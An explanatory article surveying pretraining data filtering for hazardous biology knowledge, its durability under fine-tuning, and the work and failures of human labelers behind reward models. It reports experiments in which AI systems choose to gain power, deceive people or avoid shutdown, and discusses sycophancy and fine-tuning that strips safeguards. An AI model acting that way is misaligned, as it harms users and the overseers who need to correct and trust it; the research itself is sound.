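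The stricter filter used only the blocklist and removed every document it caught, which was 8.4% of pretraining documents. The weaker filter did the same for most of training, but in the final phase, when the model trains on higher-quality text, it also used the classifier, which cleared nearly half of the documents the blocklist had caught. This suggests roughly how much harmless text a blocklist removes on its own.

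O'Brien and colleagues also found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions in WMDP. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868 for the first test. In a second test, the model rated each possible answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored at chance on the second test and well below the unfiltered model on the first. They showed no apparent loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension. Chen and colleagues report no correction for guessable questions, so part of their model's 33.7% may reflect skill at taking tests, which a filter for weapons text would not remove.

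### What filtering costs in useful knowledge

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested whether removing individual tokens instead of whole documents preserves more useful knowledge. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because small models learn enough of it to measure. They aimed to make the model bad at medicine while keeping it good at biology, the closest neighboring subject.

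One sample text, about growing vegetables without soil, mentions *E. coli* and salmonella in a single sentence. A document filter has to keep that sentence or discard the whole article, but a token filter can remove a few words and keep the rest. Keeping such fragments is risky because a model can learn from them. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from short phrases scattered through English documents. But a document filter strict enough to catch every fragment would delete a great deal of harmless text.

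Rathi and Radford tried two forms of token filtering. One leaves the flagged tokens in place as context but doesn't train the model to predict them, and the other also hides them behind a placeholder. The researchers compared token and document filters at thresholds that removed between 3 and 50% of the corpus, measuring loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. When both kinds of filter raised loss on medical text by the same amount, token filtering consistently raised loss on biology text less than document filtering did.

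Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For each filtered model, they calculated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed about 1/30 of the compute to match the document-filtered model, and less than 1/7,000 to match the model with hidden tokens. Prediction improves slowly as compute increases, so even a moderate gap in ability corresponds to a very large ratio.

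The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered their scores in biology but not in other subjects. In its written answers, a filtered model could use medical words but rarely did so correctly. For example, it called bone cysts "a type of bacteria".

Token filtering depends on good labels. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens. When they added random errors, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold to remove more text, but this makes the model worse at everything. A larger model is then needed to recover the useful knowledge from the remaining text.

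In some fields even single sentences are hard to sort because, as *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) points out, hazardous and harmless knowledge can share vocabulary, concepts and causal structures. The paper proposes leaving hazardous sentences in the corpus and putting a marker before each one, so that the model learns the material and also learns to treat it differently. The resulting refusals spread to related harmless questions much less than refusals from ordinary safety training. Chen and colleagues object to marking methods in general because the model still learns the harmful material.

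### How long the ignorance lasts

Durability matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. A user can fine-tune such a model by training it further on a small collection of text. Several hundred steps or fewer are usually enough to undo the safeguards that developers add in post-training.

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on 305 million tokens of text about hazardous biology, over 10,000 steps. The models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with post-training safeguards. One of these safeguards was circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

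Still, 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the models' original training data. The team acknowledges that anyone able to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands. It expects the shortage of good text to be a bigger obstacle, since the WMDP data and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

Other researchers have found that filtered models relearn the removed material much sooner. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical fifth of a corpus and trained a model with about one billion parameters on the rest. The model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, a document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much fine-tuning to catch up as a model that had gone through unlearning, which is meant to remove knowledge after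 training. A model trained with hidden tokens needed 13 times as much.

The gap between 100,000 tokens and 305 million is mostly due to differences in what the researchers measured. Glarou and Jaggi, like Rathi and Radford, counted a model as recovered once it predicted medical text well, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their model could answer questions. A model can probably learn a field's vocabulary and phrasing long before it learns enough facts to answer questions about it, and an attacker would need the facts. Glarou and Jaggi also used smaller models and gave the attacker the training settings that worked fastest.

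Glarou and Jaggi's own method combines filtering with training steps that make the model worse at predicting the most medical documents, one after every 50 steps of normal training. This raised the amount of text needed for recovery to about 2.1 million tokens, 20 times as much as with filtering alone, and barely changed how well the model predicted general text. The advantage over filtering was larger in bigger models. But 2.1 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's original training.

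Removing text from training also offers no protection when someone gives the model the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with a particular scientific abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave the best overall protection, but every combination failed when someone both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The researchers add that a model gives little extra help when a person could find the same text with a search engine. This is less reassuring if the task is to combine many sources, which a search engine doesn't do.

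### Whether filtering is worth its cost

In 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, explained publicly why the company did not think filtering training data was the right way to prevent its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. Wei acknowledged the appeal of a model that doesn't know the subject, because neither a clever prompt nor the theft of the model would then be dangerous. But filtering out only text directly related to weapons had relatively small effects. Broader filtering gave mixed results, and Wei thought making it work would probably mean removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would be much less useful to scientists.

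Wei also argued that models increasingly do their own research with tools instead of relying on what they learned in training. Anthropic had also tried filtering material of that kind, but this did not give enough assurance. The company prefers classifiers that check a finished model's prompts and answers, because it can update them whenever someone finds a way around them. Wei added that the balance might differ for other risks, especially in subjects with few harmless uses.

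Kyle O'Brien, one of the two lead researchers on *Deep Ignorance*, replied that Anthropic had not published the evidence. Outsiders could not tell whether it had used a simple blocklist or several stages of filtering, whether its tests resembled textbook questions or practical tasks, or whether it had run the experiments at all instead of extrapolating from simpler ones. O'Brien also asked what had replaced the deleted text. In *Deep Ignorance*, replacing the flagged documents with general biology text had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge.

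O'Brien also argued that developers of open-weight models have few alternatives to removing text before training. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. A user who runs a model on their own computer can switch off any program that checks its inputs and outputs, and the developer can't monitor use or recall the copies. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, for example, had more than three million downloads a month.

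The two positions are compatible on this point because Wei was writing about models that Anthropic runs on its own servers. Anthropic can screen every request to those models and withdraw a faulty one, so filtering has to be worth the added effort when other safeguards already work fairly well. For an open-weight model, even a barrier that a determined expert could overcome may be worth having.

Researchers disagree about how much science a filter has to remove, and the published experiments don't settle this. Anthropic presented its drop of 2.9 points as a success in 2025, but the result is consistent with Wei's report of small effects. *Deep Ignorance* shows that a model can lose most of its knowledge of a hazardous specialty without an apparent loss elsewhere, but its unfiltered model got only about half of the original WMDP biology questions right. Neither experiment tested a model that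 could plan original laboratory work. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering works better for entire fields of science or engineering than for niche topics. They also cite a study that found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, and note that developers publish too little about their filters for outsiders to explain such differences.

O'Brien suggested avoiding part of the tradeoff by making two models. The general public would use a model trained on filtered text. The developer would train a second copy on the removed text and offer that copy only to registered users such as biologists. Rathi and Radford make a similar proposal, and estimate that adding the knowledge back would be fairly efficient for a developer but expensive for an attacker. The plan would reduce the harm to science, but it depends on checking who the users are and keeping the second model from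 being stolen.

Developers of biological models already filter their training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the makers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the makers of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. Researchers later strengthened some of Evo 2's hazardous abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes. Nobody knows how much the filter had achieved, because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

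### Missing knowledge and bad conduct

All the experiments so far tried to keep a model from knowing something. Filters for toxic text are meant to keep it from behaving badly instead, and the evidence that removing text does this is much weaker. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from the *Safety Pretraining* project, whose developers had filtered out toxic and generally harmful text. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

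O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from what a model needs to learn. A scientific fact is precise and appears in only a few documents, so a model that was never trained on them is unlikely to infer it. An insult requires no special knowledge, because its words appear in ordinary text and a model can combine them without having been trained on abusive forums.

A model may also need to recognize bad conduct to avoid it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by adding toxic text to the training data. They trained models with about one billion parameters on a mix of C4, a filtered web corpus, and 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and raised the 4chan share from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points.

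They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. Prompting adds an instruction to be respectful. Steering finds the pattern of internal activity that goes with toxic text and shifts the model away from that pattern as it writes. They also trained the models on example answers and on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows toxicity on two sets of test prompts, scored from 0 to 100 by Perspective API.

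| Treatment | Toxigen, clean text | Toxigen, 10% from 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean text | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompting | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Pairs of answers | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

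Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained without it. After every treatment it was less toxic, although example answers made only a small difference. With steering, toxicity was lowest when around 10% of the training text came from 4chan, and rose again beyond that. Li and colleagues attribute the result to how models store concepts. A concept that rarely appears in training shares its internal representation with unrelated concepts, so suppressing it damages them too. More examples give the concept a more distinct representation. Consistent with this, simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity detected toxicity slightly better in the model trained on 4chan text.

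The figures for strong steering exaggerate the benefit, because strong steering harmed the 4chan model's general ability to predict text more than the clean model's. Medium steering of the 4chan model did about as much harm as strong steering of the clean one, so comparing those two is fairer. The 4chan model was then far less toxic on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The result for training on pairs of answers is more convincing, because both models were almost equally good at general prediction.

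Li and colleagues also attacked the strongly steered models with 200 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model and 46% on the clean one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The models were also small and trained on at most 26 billion tokens. The experiment is a good reason not to assume that cleaner text makes a safer model, but it is too limited to show that developers should use 10% 4chan text.

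Filtering out hazardous knowledge could make a model harder to control if learning to refuse questions on a subject properly requires knowledge of that subject. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with medical tokens hidden refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in other refusals. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think that refusing medical questions is easier than recognizing toxicity because the model only has to detect unfamiliar words. The filtered models were worse at distinguishing between medical fields, so a developer could not easily train them to refuse questions about infectious disease but answer those about neurology.

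Training text about AI can also affect how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each, using about 20,000 GPU-hours per model. They trained one on unfiltered text. For another, they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI and of menacing non-human minds such as the computer HAL 9000, about 9% of the corpus. They trained the other two on the unfiltered text plus synthetic stories, articles and papers about AI systems, which behaved badly in one model's added text and well in the other's. These additions made up about 1% of the training text.

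The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of situations with two possible actions. The bad option would typically help the AI gain power, deceive people or avoid being shut down. The synthetic documents covered situations from the set of questions based on articles, but not from the set based on textbooks.

| Text in pretraining | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
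|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad conduct added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good conduct added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering improved the model's behavior, but adding good examples worked much better, including on questions the examples did not cover. The unfiltered model was not far from choosing the bad option half the time, as a model with no preference would. The good examples often show an AI considering the bad action and rejecting it, as Tice and colleagues point out, while the filtered model was trained on almost no text about such choices.

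The differences partly remained after post-training. When all four models had received the same post-training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose badly 34% of the time and the model trained with good examples 9%. The model trained on text about bad conduct also did better than the unfiltered one, much as in Li and colleagues' experiment. Adding good examples lowered average scores on general ability tests by two to four percentage points. The conduct test was simple, with one short situation and two answers at a time, and a model that chooses well there may act differently during a long task.

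Testing a model's conduct only before post-training can also hide an effect of its pretraining text. Minder and colleagues inserted moral comments into harmful documents. At the end of pretraining, their model scored only 2.8 points better than an ordinary one on a test of risky AI conduct. After post-training designed to bring out the intended character, the gap was 18.2 points.

Some text about AI may still be worth removing because of the knowledge it contains. Tice and colleagues cite detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model work out when it is being monitored. Chen and colleagues also suggest removing research papers that describe effective ways for an AI to deceive or sabotage.

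### Looser quality filters for larger models

Quality filters remove far more text than safety filters, and they may become less useful as training budgets grow. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of it. They trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the text many times. The smallest models did better with most of the filtered versions than with the unfiltered sample. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered sample gave the best results, but only after much more training.

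Adding documents with their words in random order even improved sufficiently large models, probably because related words still appeared together. The researchers expect false statements that look like good text to do more harm. But in a small check of Common Crawl, they found that pages supporting a correct exam answer outnumbered pages contradicting it by more than ten to one.

Mohri and colleagues project from experiments with larger samples that using all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection would beat using a standard filter at about 10³⁰ computing operations, some 2,000 times the largest training run in the estimate they cite. This is a long extrapolation, because their largest sample had only 10 billion tokens. They expect filtering to remain important wherever compute is limited.

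The researchers measured general ability, not dangerous knowledge or conduct, so their results are not a reason to stop removing hazardous text. If developers loosen their quality filters, their safety filters will have more text to check. A model that can learn from scrambled sentences may also learn from the few hazardous passages that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford instead found that filtering became more effective as models grew to 1.8 billion parameters, but they warn that this trend could reverse in much larger models and call for tests above seven billion parameters.

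## What paid labelers do and where their judgement fails

Labelers write new texts and judge the model's answers, whereas filters only choose among existing texts. Much of this work still follows a pattern that OpenAI set in 2022 with InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that it trained to follow instructions.

### The work itself

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI. For their first task, the contractors worked out what each prompt's writer wanted and wrote a good response. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to imitate their responses to about 13,000 prompts. Labelers also wrote most of these prompts, because customers at the time rarely gave GPT-3 plain instructions.

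For each of about 33,000 prompts, a labeler also ranked between four and nine answers from OpenAI's models, with ties allowed. Before ranking, the labeler gave each answer a quality score from 1 to 7 and checked it against a list of faults, such as made-up facts, violent content or harmful advice. The team at first asked whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because labelers had to speculate too much about how somebody would use the text.

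Labelers can also look for a model's failures by trying to get it to give bad answers. Ouyang and colleagues only suggested this as a next step. Labelers would find the model's worst behavior, and the developer would add labeled examples of it to the training data. This kind of testing has since become a regular job at labeling companies.

The workforce has changed more than the tasks. According to Axios' *New gig alert* (2025), Mercor pays doctors and lawyers to train AI, and OpenAI has reportedly worked with former investment bankers and Juilliard students. Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers* describes a project in which hundreds of people wrote prompts and ideal answers, then a detailed checklist of what made each answer ideal. A checklist has one advantage over a ranking, which is that a model grader can apply it to answers no person has read.

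The number of labelers has grown too. Citing an internal document, Cox (2026) reports in 404 Media's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. Scale AI has lost much of its place in this market since Meta invested $14.3 billion in it in 2025, which raised concerns that Meta would learn about its rivals' work. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) reports that Google also planned to leave.

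### Screening, instructions and agreement

OpenAI tested candidates before hiring them to label data for InstructGPT. Candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked sample answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7. The approximate cut-offs were 75% agreement with the researchers and a writing score of 6. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review of reinforcement learning from human feedback, lists agreement with experts and agreement among labelers as the two standard screening criteria. Both criteria make the labels more consistent, but they also favor people who see things the way the researchers do.

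The written instructions asked for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, but the priorities changed during the project. Labelers put helpfulness first when producing training data, then truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so OpenAI tested the model against priorities it had not trained it on. Ouyang and colleagues explain that they had left the difficult decisions about refusals for later. They write that perhaps the model's greatest limitation was that it usually did what a user asked, even when this could cause harm.

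Screened labelers who compared the same answers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Labelers from the same suppliers who had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening did not make labelers more consistent with one another here. In an earlier project on summaries, OpenAI researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. If two people choosing at random would agree half the time, 72.6% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45, nearly the same as that of the two linguistics students who judged filtered sentences.

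Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Training on human labels can work this well even when individual labels are unreliable, because random mistakes largely cancel out over tens of thousands of comparisons. But the model still learns the mistakes that most labelers share.

### From rankings to a reward model

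During reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers that nobody has ranked. OpenAI therefore trained a reward model, which gives any answer a score, r. It first split each ranking into pairs. Four ranked answers make 6 pairs, and nine make 36. For each pair, the reward model's two scores imply a probability that a labeler would prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

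The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2, the calculation is:

- Difference in scores: 1.2 − 0.2 = 1
- Probability that a labeler prefers A: 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) = 0.73
- Loss if the labeler did prefer A: −ln(0.73) = 0.31
- Loss if the labeler preferred B: −ln(0.27) = 1.31

The loss measures how badly the reward model predicted the labeler's choice. Training changes the reward model to reduce the average loss, mostly by raising the score of the answer the labeler chose and lowering the score of the other. The change is larger when the reward model gave the labeler's choice a low probability.

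Only the difference between two scores matters. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 73%, so a high score means only that labelers would probably prefer the answer to others, not that it is good. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the answers labelers wrote themselves averaged 0.

In a test, such reward models predicted labelers' choices 72.4% of the time, about as often as one labeler agreed with another. OpenAI then had the language model answer about 31,000 further prompts and trained it to earn higher scores from the reward model. It also penalized the language model for drifting from its earlier behavior, because a reward model can be badly wrong about answers unlike those it learned from.

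### What happens to the minority

Suppose ten labelers compare a blunt answer, A, with a gentler one, B, and seven prefer A. The average loss is lowest when the reward model predicts a 70% probability that A is preferred, which requires A's score to exceed B's by ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. The reward model has then learned the split correctly, but reinforcement learning favors higher scores, so it pushes the language model toward blunt answers in general rather than toward giving them 70% of the time. The penalty for drifting only limits how far this goes. The three labelers who preferred B get an assistant that mostly answers in a way they liked less.

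The scores also don't show why labelers split. A seven-to-three split can come from seven people who like blunt answers and three who find them hurtful, or from ten people who hardly care and choose almost at random. To save money, OpenAI assigned most comparisons to only one labeler each, so it often couldn't tell whether a choice was disputed. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the average preference may be the wrong target. For text that particularly affects a minority, they suggest giving more weight to labelers from that group.

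*Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes, Madaan et al., 2023), a survey of research on human feedback, lists several causes of disagreement among labelers, including unclear tasks, underqualified labelers and questions with more than one reasonable answer. Each cause needs a different remedy. Estimating how reliable each labeler is and giving less weight to the least reliable makes sense if they are careless, but it suppresses legitimate views if they disagree because they belong to a group that sees the question differently.

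### What people notice that filters miss

OpenAI's instructions for evaluating InstructGPT include an example of a bad answer that contains only harmless words. A user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, and the model replies that this is not totally clear. No blocklist or toxicity classifier would flag the reply, but it accepts the false premise that she went to jail. Under the instructions, labelers should favor an answer that corrects the premise.

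Other examples depend on what the user meant. "Football" doesn't have to mean American football, and a polite reply to an invitation shouldn't make up an excuse for declining it. Labelers also marked whether each answer was inappropriate for a customer assistant, which is partly a matter of tone. A person can judge all this by reading the request and the answer together, but a word-based filter can't.

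On tasks that required the model to use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It improved less on toxicity, which filters are designed to detect. It was less toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but about as toxic otherwise.

Labelers also did not know where an answer would appear or who had asked for it, so they had to guess from the prompt alone what the customer wanted. A model can learn the wrong lesson from a sensible instruction to labelers. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged partly because they had told labelers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty.

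### Mistakes that sound confident

Labelers can read a fluent answer easily but have difficulty checking it. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to look for ten kinds of error in summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and a different group to rate the same texts for overall quality. They calculated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusals to answer lowered it the most, while factual errors and statements that misrepresented the source text lowered it much less. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn to penalize refusals more than falsehoods.

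In a second experiment, the researchers instructed models to write either assertively or cautiously, without telling the crowdworkers. They also carefully checked a sample of 300 texts themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in the assertive texts. They reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer in the cautious ones.

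The crowdworkers were paying attention, so carelessness doesn't explain their misjudgements. When the researchers slipped in answers that belonged to a different prompt, the crowdworkers rated them lower more than 97% of the time. But noticing that an answer is off topic takes a few seconds, while checking its facts can take much longer. The researchers compared the crowdworkers' judgements with their own, which they admit are not strictly unbiased, and the models date from 2023. Today's models make fewer obvious mistakes, which probably makes the remaining ones harder for a non-specialist to find.

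Specialist knowledge matters even in tasks that look ordinary. Fernandes and colleagues cite a comparison of machine translation systems in which crowdworkers ranked the systems completely differently from professional translators, and their ratings were less reliable than an automatic measure.

One solution is to have labelers skip what they can't judge, as OpenAI generally told InstructGPT's labelers to do. Google had a similar rule. According to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), a study by the nonprofit TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, Google changed the rule in late 2024 and encouraged raters to rate the parts of an answer they understood. A rater who can follow only the style of a medical answer will then reward it for style.

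Hiring experts helps only if the developer gives them tasks that need their expertise and trusts their answers. A worker with a doctorate told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the company had recruited biology specialists but, with one exception, gave them the same work as people without advanced degrees. A business specialist said that someone who did not know the subject had marked down one of their answers. These are individual accounts, but they show how a developer could hire experts without getting their knowledge into the data.

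### A liking for agreement

People may also prefer an answer because it agrees with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this in 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful answer. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the choice.

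Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer won, though not always the best. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, so an agreeable answer would beat an otherwise equal one at most about 56% of the time. Truthfulness also improved an answer's chances. In a separate test, people usually, but not always, preferred an answer that corrected a user's mistake over a well-written one that confirmed it.

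Agreeing with users is a fault only when they are wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a model grader to judge both whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer endorsed it. The grader matched the majority verdict of three researchers on 92% of 299 examples. The table shows how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one, and how often it was less so. The last column gives the difference between these two rates for moral or interpersonal claims that the grader rated invalid.

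| Dataset | Who chose | More agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

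In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. When they differed, the gap was often largest for claims that deserved agreement, such as correct statements of fact. The exception is Chatbot Arena, whose raters were not paid labelers and strongly preferred answers that endorsed a bad moral claim. The annotators for Community Alignment, a project designed to study diverse values, slightly preferred answers that didn't endorse one. The datasets also contain different questions and answers, so the choice of raters may not explain all of the difference.

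Together, these results make it unlikely that models flatter users simply because paid labelers like flattery. A weaker version of this explanation is still plausible. If users in a dataset are mostly right, labelers will mostly reward agreement for good reasons, and, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out, the reward model may learn to reward agreement in general. Training against that reward model then encourages agreement in every answer. But when Sharma and colleagues used the reward model behind Claude 2 to select answers and for training, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. In the best-known case, the ChatGPT update of April 2025, OpenAI had added users' ratings to the reward signal, so labelers were not the only influence.

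### Whose judgement the model learns

Nineteen of InstructGPT's labelers answered a demographic survey. About half described themselves as Southeast Asian, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each. Three quarters were under 35 and none was over 64. Around 96% of the training data was in English. The respondents were hardly typical of the people who now use language models, and Ouyang and colleagues don't claim they were.

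The differences matter most for questions without a factual answer. Fernandes and colleagues cite research in which people from different backgrounds disagreed about what counts as toxic, and report that the disagreement is especially pronounced in ethical judgements. They also cite several studies in which training on human feedback moved models closer to liberal American views on controversial subjects. The developers' preferences may contribute to this shift, as well as the labelers' own opinions. OpenAI's researchers wrote the labeling instructions for InstructGPT, chose labelers who agreed with them and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and they acknowledge that the model learned the researchers' preferences too.

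Ouyang and colleagues tested how well their reward models predicted the choices of labelers they hadn't trained on. They divided the labelers into five groups with about the same amount of data each, trained on four and predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 72.4% for labelers in the training groups to 69.6% for the held-out group, which shows that the models had learned more than the tastes of a few individuals. But because all five groups came from the same screened pool, the test can't show how well the models would predict the choices of retired people or speakers of other languages.

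### Haste and unclear instructions

InstructGPT's labelers seem to have had unusually good conditions for careful work. Everyone who answered a satisfaction survey said the instructions were clear, and most enjoyed the task. The team was small, and they could ask the researchers questions directly.

AWU-CWA and TechEquity found a very different situation when they surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them between April and July 2025. Many worked on Google products through outside vendors. Recruiting through social media and workers' networks may have attracted people with complaints, and some participants rated search results or moderated content instead of training language models. The percentages are therefore a poor estimate for the whole industry, but the workers' descriptions explain how careless labels happen.

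Sixty-nine percent of the workers had an estimated time for each task, and more than half of these said it was often too short to do the task accurately. One described having five minutes to read, grade and comment on an essay-length text. Another said the system allowed five minutes to check a video for rule violations, even if the video lasted three hours, and that extra time was unpaid. Under such rules, a labeler who exceeds the limit to check a doubtful fact does so without pay.

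Payment rules can also distort the search for failures. A former worker for the labeling platform Outlier had two hours to make a model misbehave and would earn nothing if they failed. Workers in this position have good reason to reuse an attack they know will work. The developer would then collect many examples of a weakness it already knows about and few of the unusual weaknesses it needs to find.

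Only 14% of respondents found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear, and 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they had too little training. When instructions leave something out, labelers have to fill the gap themselves, and *Bridging the Gap* warns that they may then judge a slightly different task from the one the researchers intended. Their answers may still agree with each other, so the usual quality check, which measures agreement, would miss the problem. One fact checker guessed that poor instructions caused three quarters of all unusable work. If that guess is even roughly right, removing individual labelers for bad work will often leave the cause in place.

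### Labelers who use AI, and one who chose the worst answers

Developers who pay for human judgement don't always receive it. On 22 September 2026, Cox reported that several contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. One said this happened "all the time" and that reviewers had caught "tons" in a group of thousands. Another, who admitted using AI and produced a termination letter, said they needed "a little boost" and felt no joy in the work.

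Contractors who check other contractors' work may not use AI, including translation tools and the writing assistant Grammarly. They may not use AI detectors either, because the internal document describes these as unreliable. Instead they look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of chatbots and suspiciously fast work, and they judge the overall pattern. They must not tell a suspect which signs they noticed, since this would make AI use easier to hide. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said it removes people as soon as it confirms that they used AI.

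These rules may be the best available, but an honest worker who is fast and writes plainly can show the same signs as a cheat. Secrecy makes such mistakes harder to correct, because workers can't answer evidence they can't see.

Contractors' use of AI also damages the data in ways that are hard to detect. Text that a contractor secretly copies from a chatbot enters the data as human writing. It may also carry over the chatbot's habits, possibly without a visible trace, as in the experiments on subliminal learning. When many labelers consult the same chatbot for their ratings, they will make the same mistakes, so their errors add up instead of partly canceling out as independent labelers' errors would.

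Cox also spoke to a contractor who had worked for various AI companies and admitted to sabotage, either choosing answers at random or picking the worst ones. The contractor doubted that this made much difference because hundreds of others were rating too.

For common kinds of question, it is reasonable to doubt that a few saboteurs could do much damage. Suppose honest labelers would prefer answer A to answer B 73% of the time, and 2% of all labelers always choose B, the worse answer. A's share then falls only to about 71.5%. Sabotage would do more damage in a specialist field where a handful of people supply all the ratings, particularly if only one of them sees each pair. Developers can catch some sabotage by mixing in questions with known answers, much as Hosking and colleagues did with answers to the wrong prompt, but a saboteur who recognizes those questions can answer them correctly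 and cheat on the rest.

### Pay and disturbing material

Respondents to the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey earned a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% were paid for that time. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, which draws on more than 50 interviews across four continents, also reports that Outlier's workers were mostly unpaid for training and meetings. By contrast, about nine in ten of the InstructGPT labelers who answered OpenAI's survey thought their pay was fair.

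Low pay is primarily a problem for the workers, but it also affects the labels. When a company doesn't pay people to study the instructions, some will skip them. Respondents had been with their employer for a median of one year, so many left soon after learning the job. Some never meant to stay. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes a graduate who joined xAI as a trainer for its chatbot Grok after looking for entry-level media work for four to five months.

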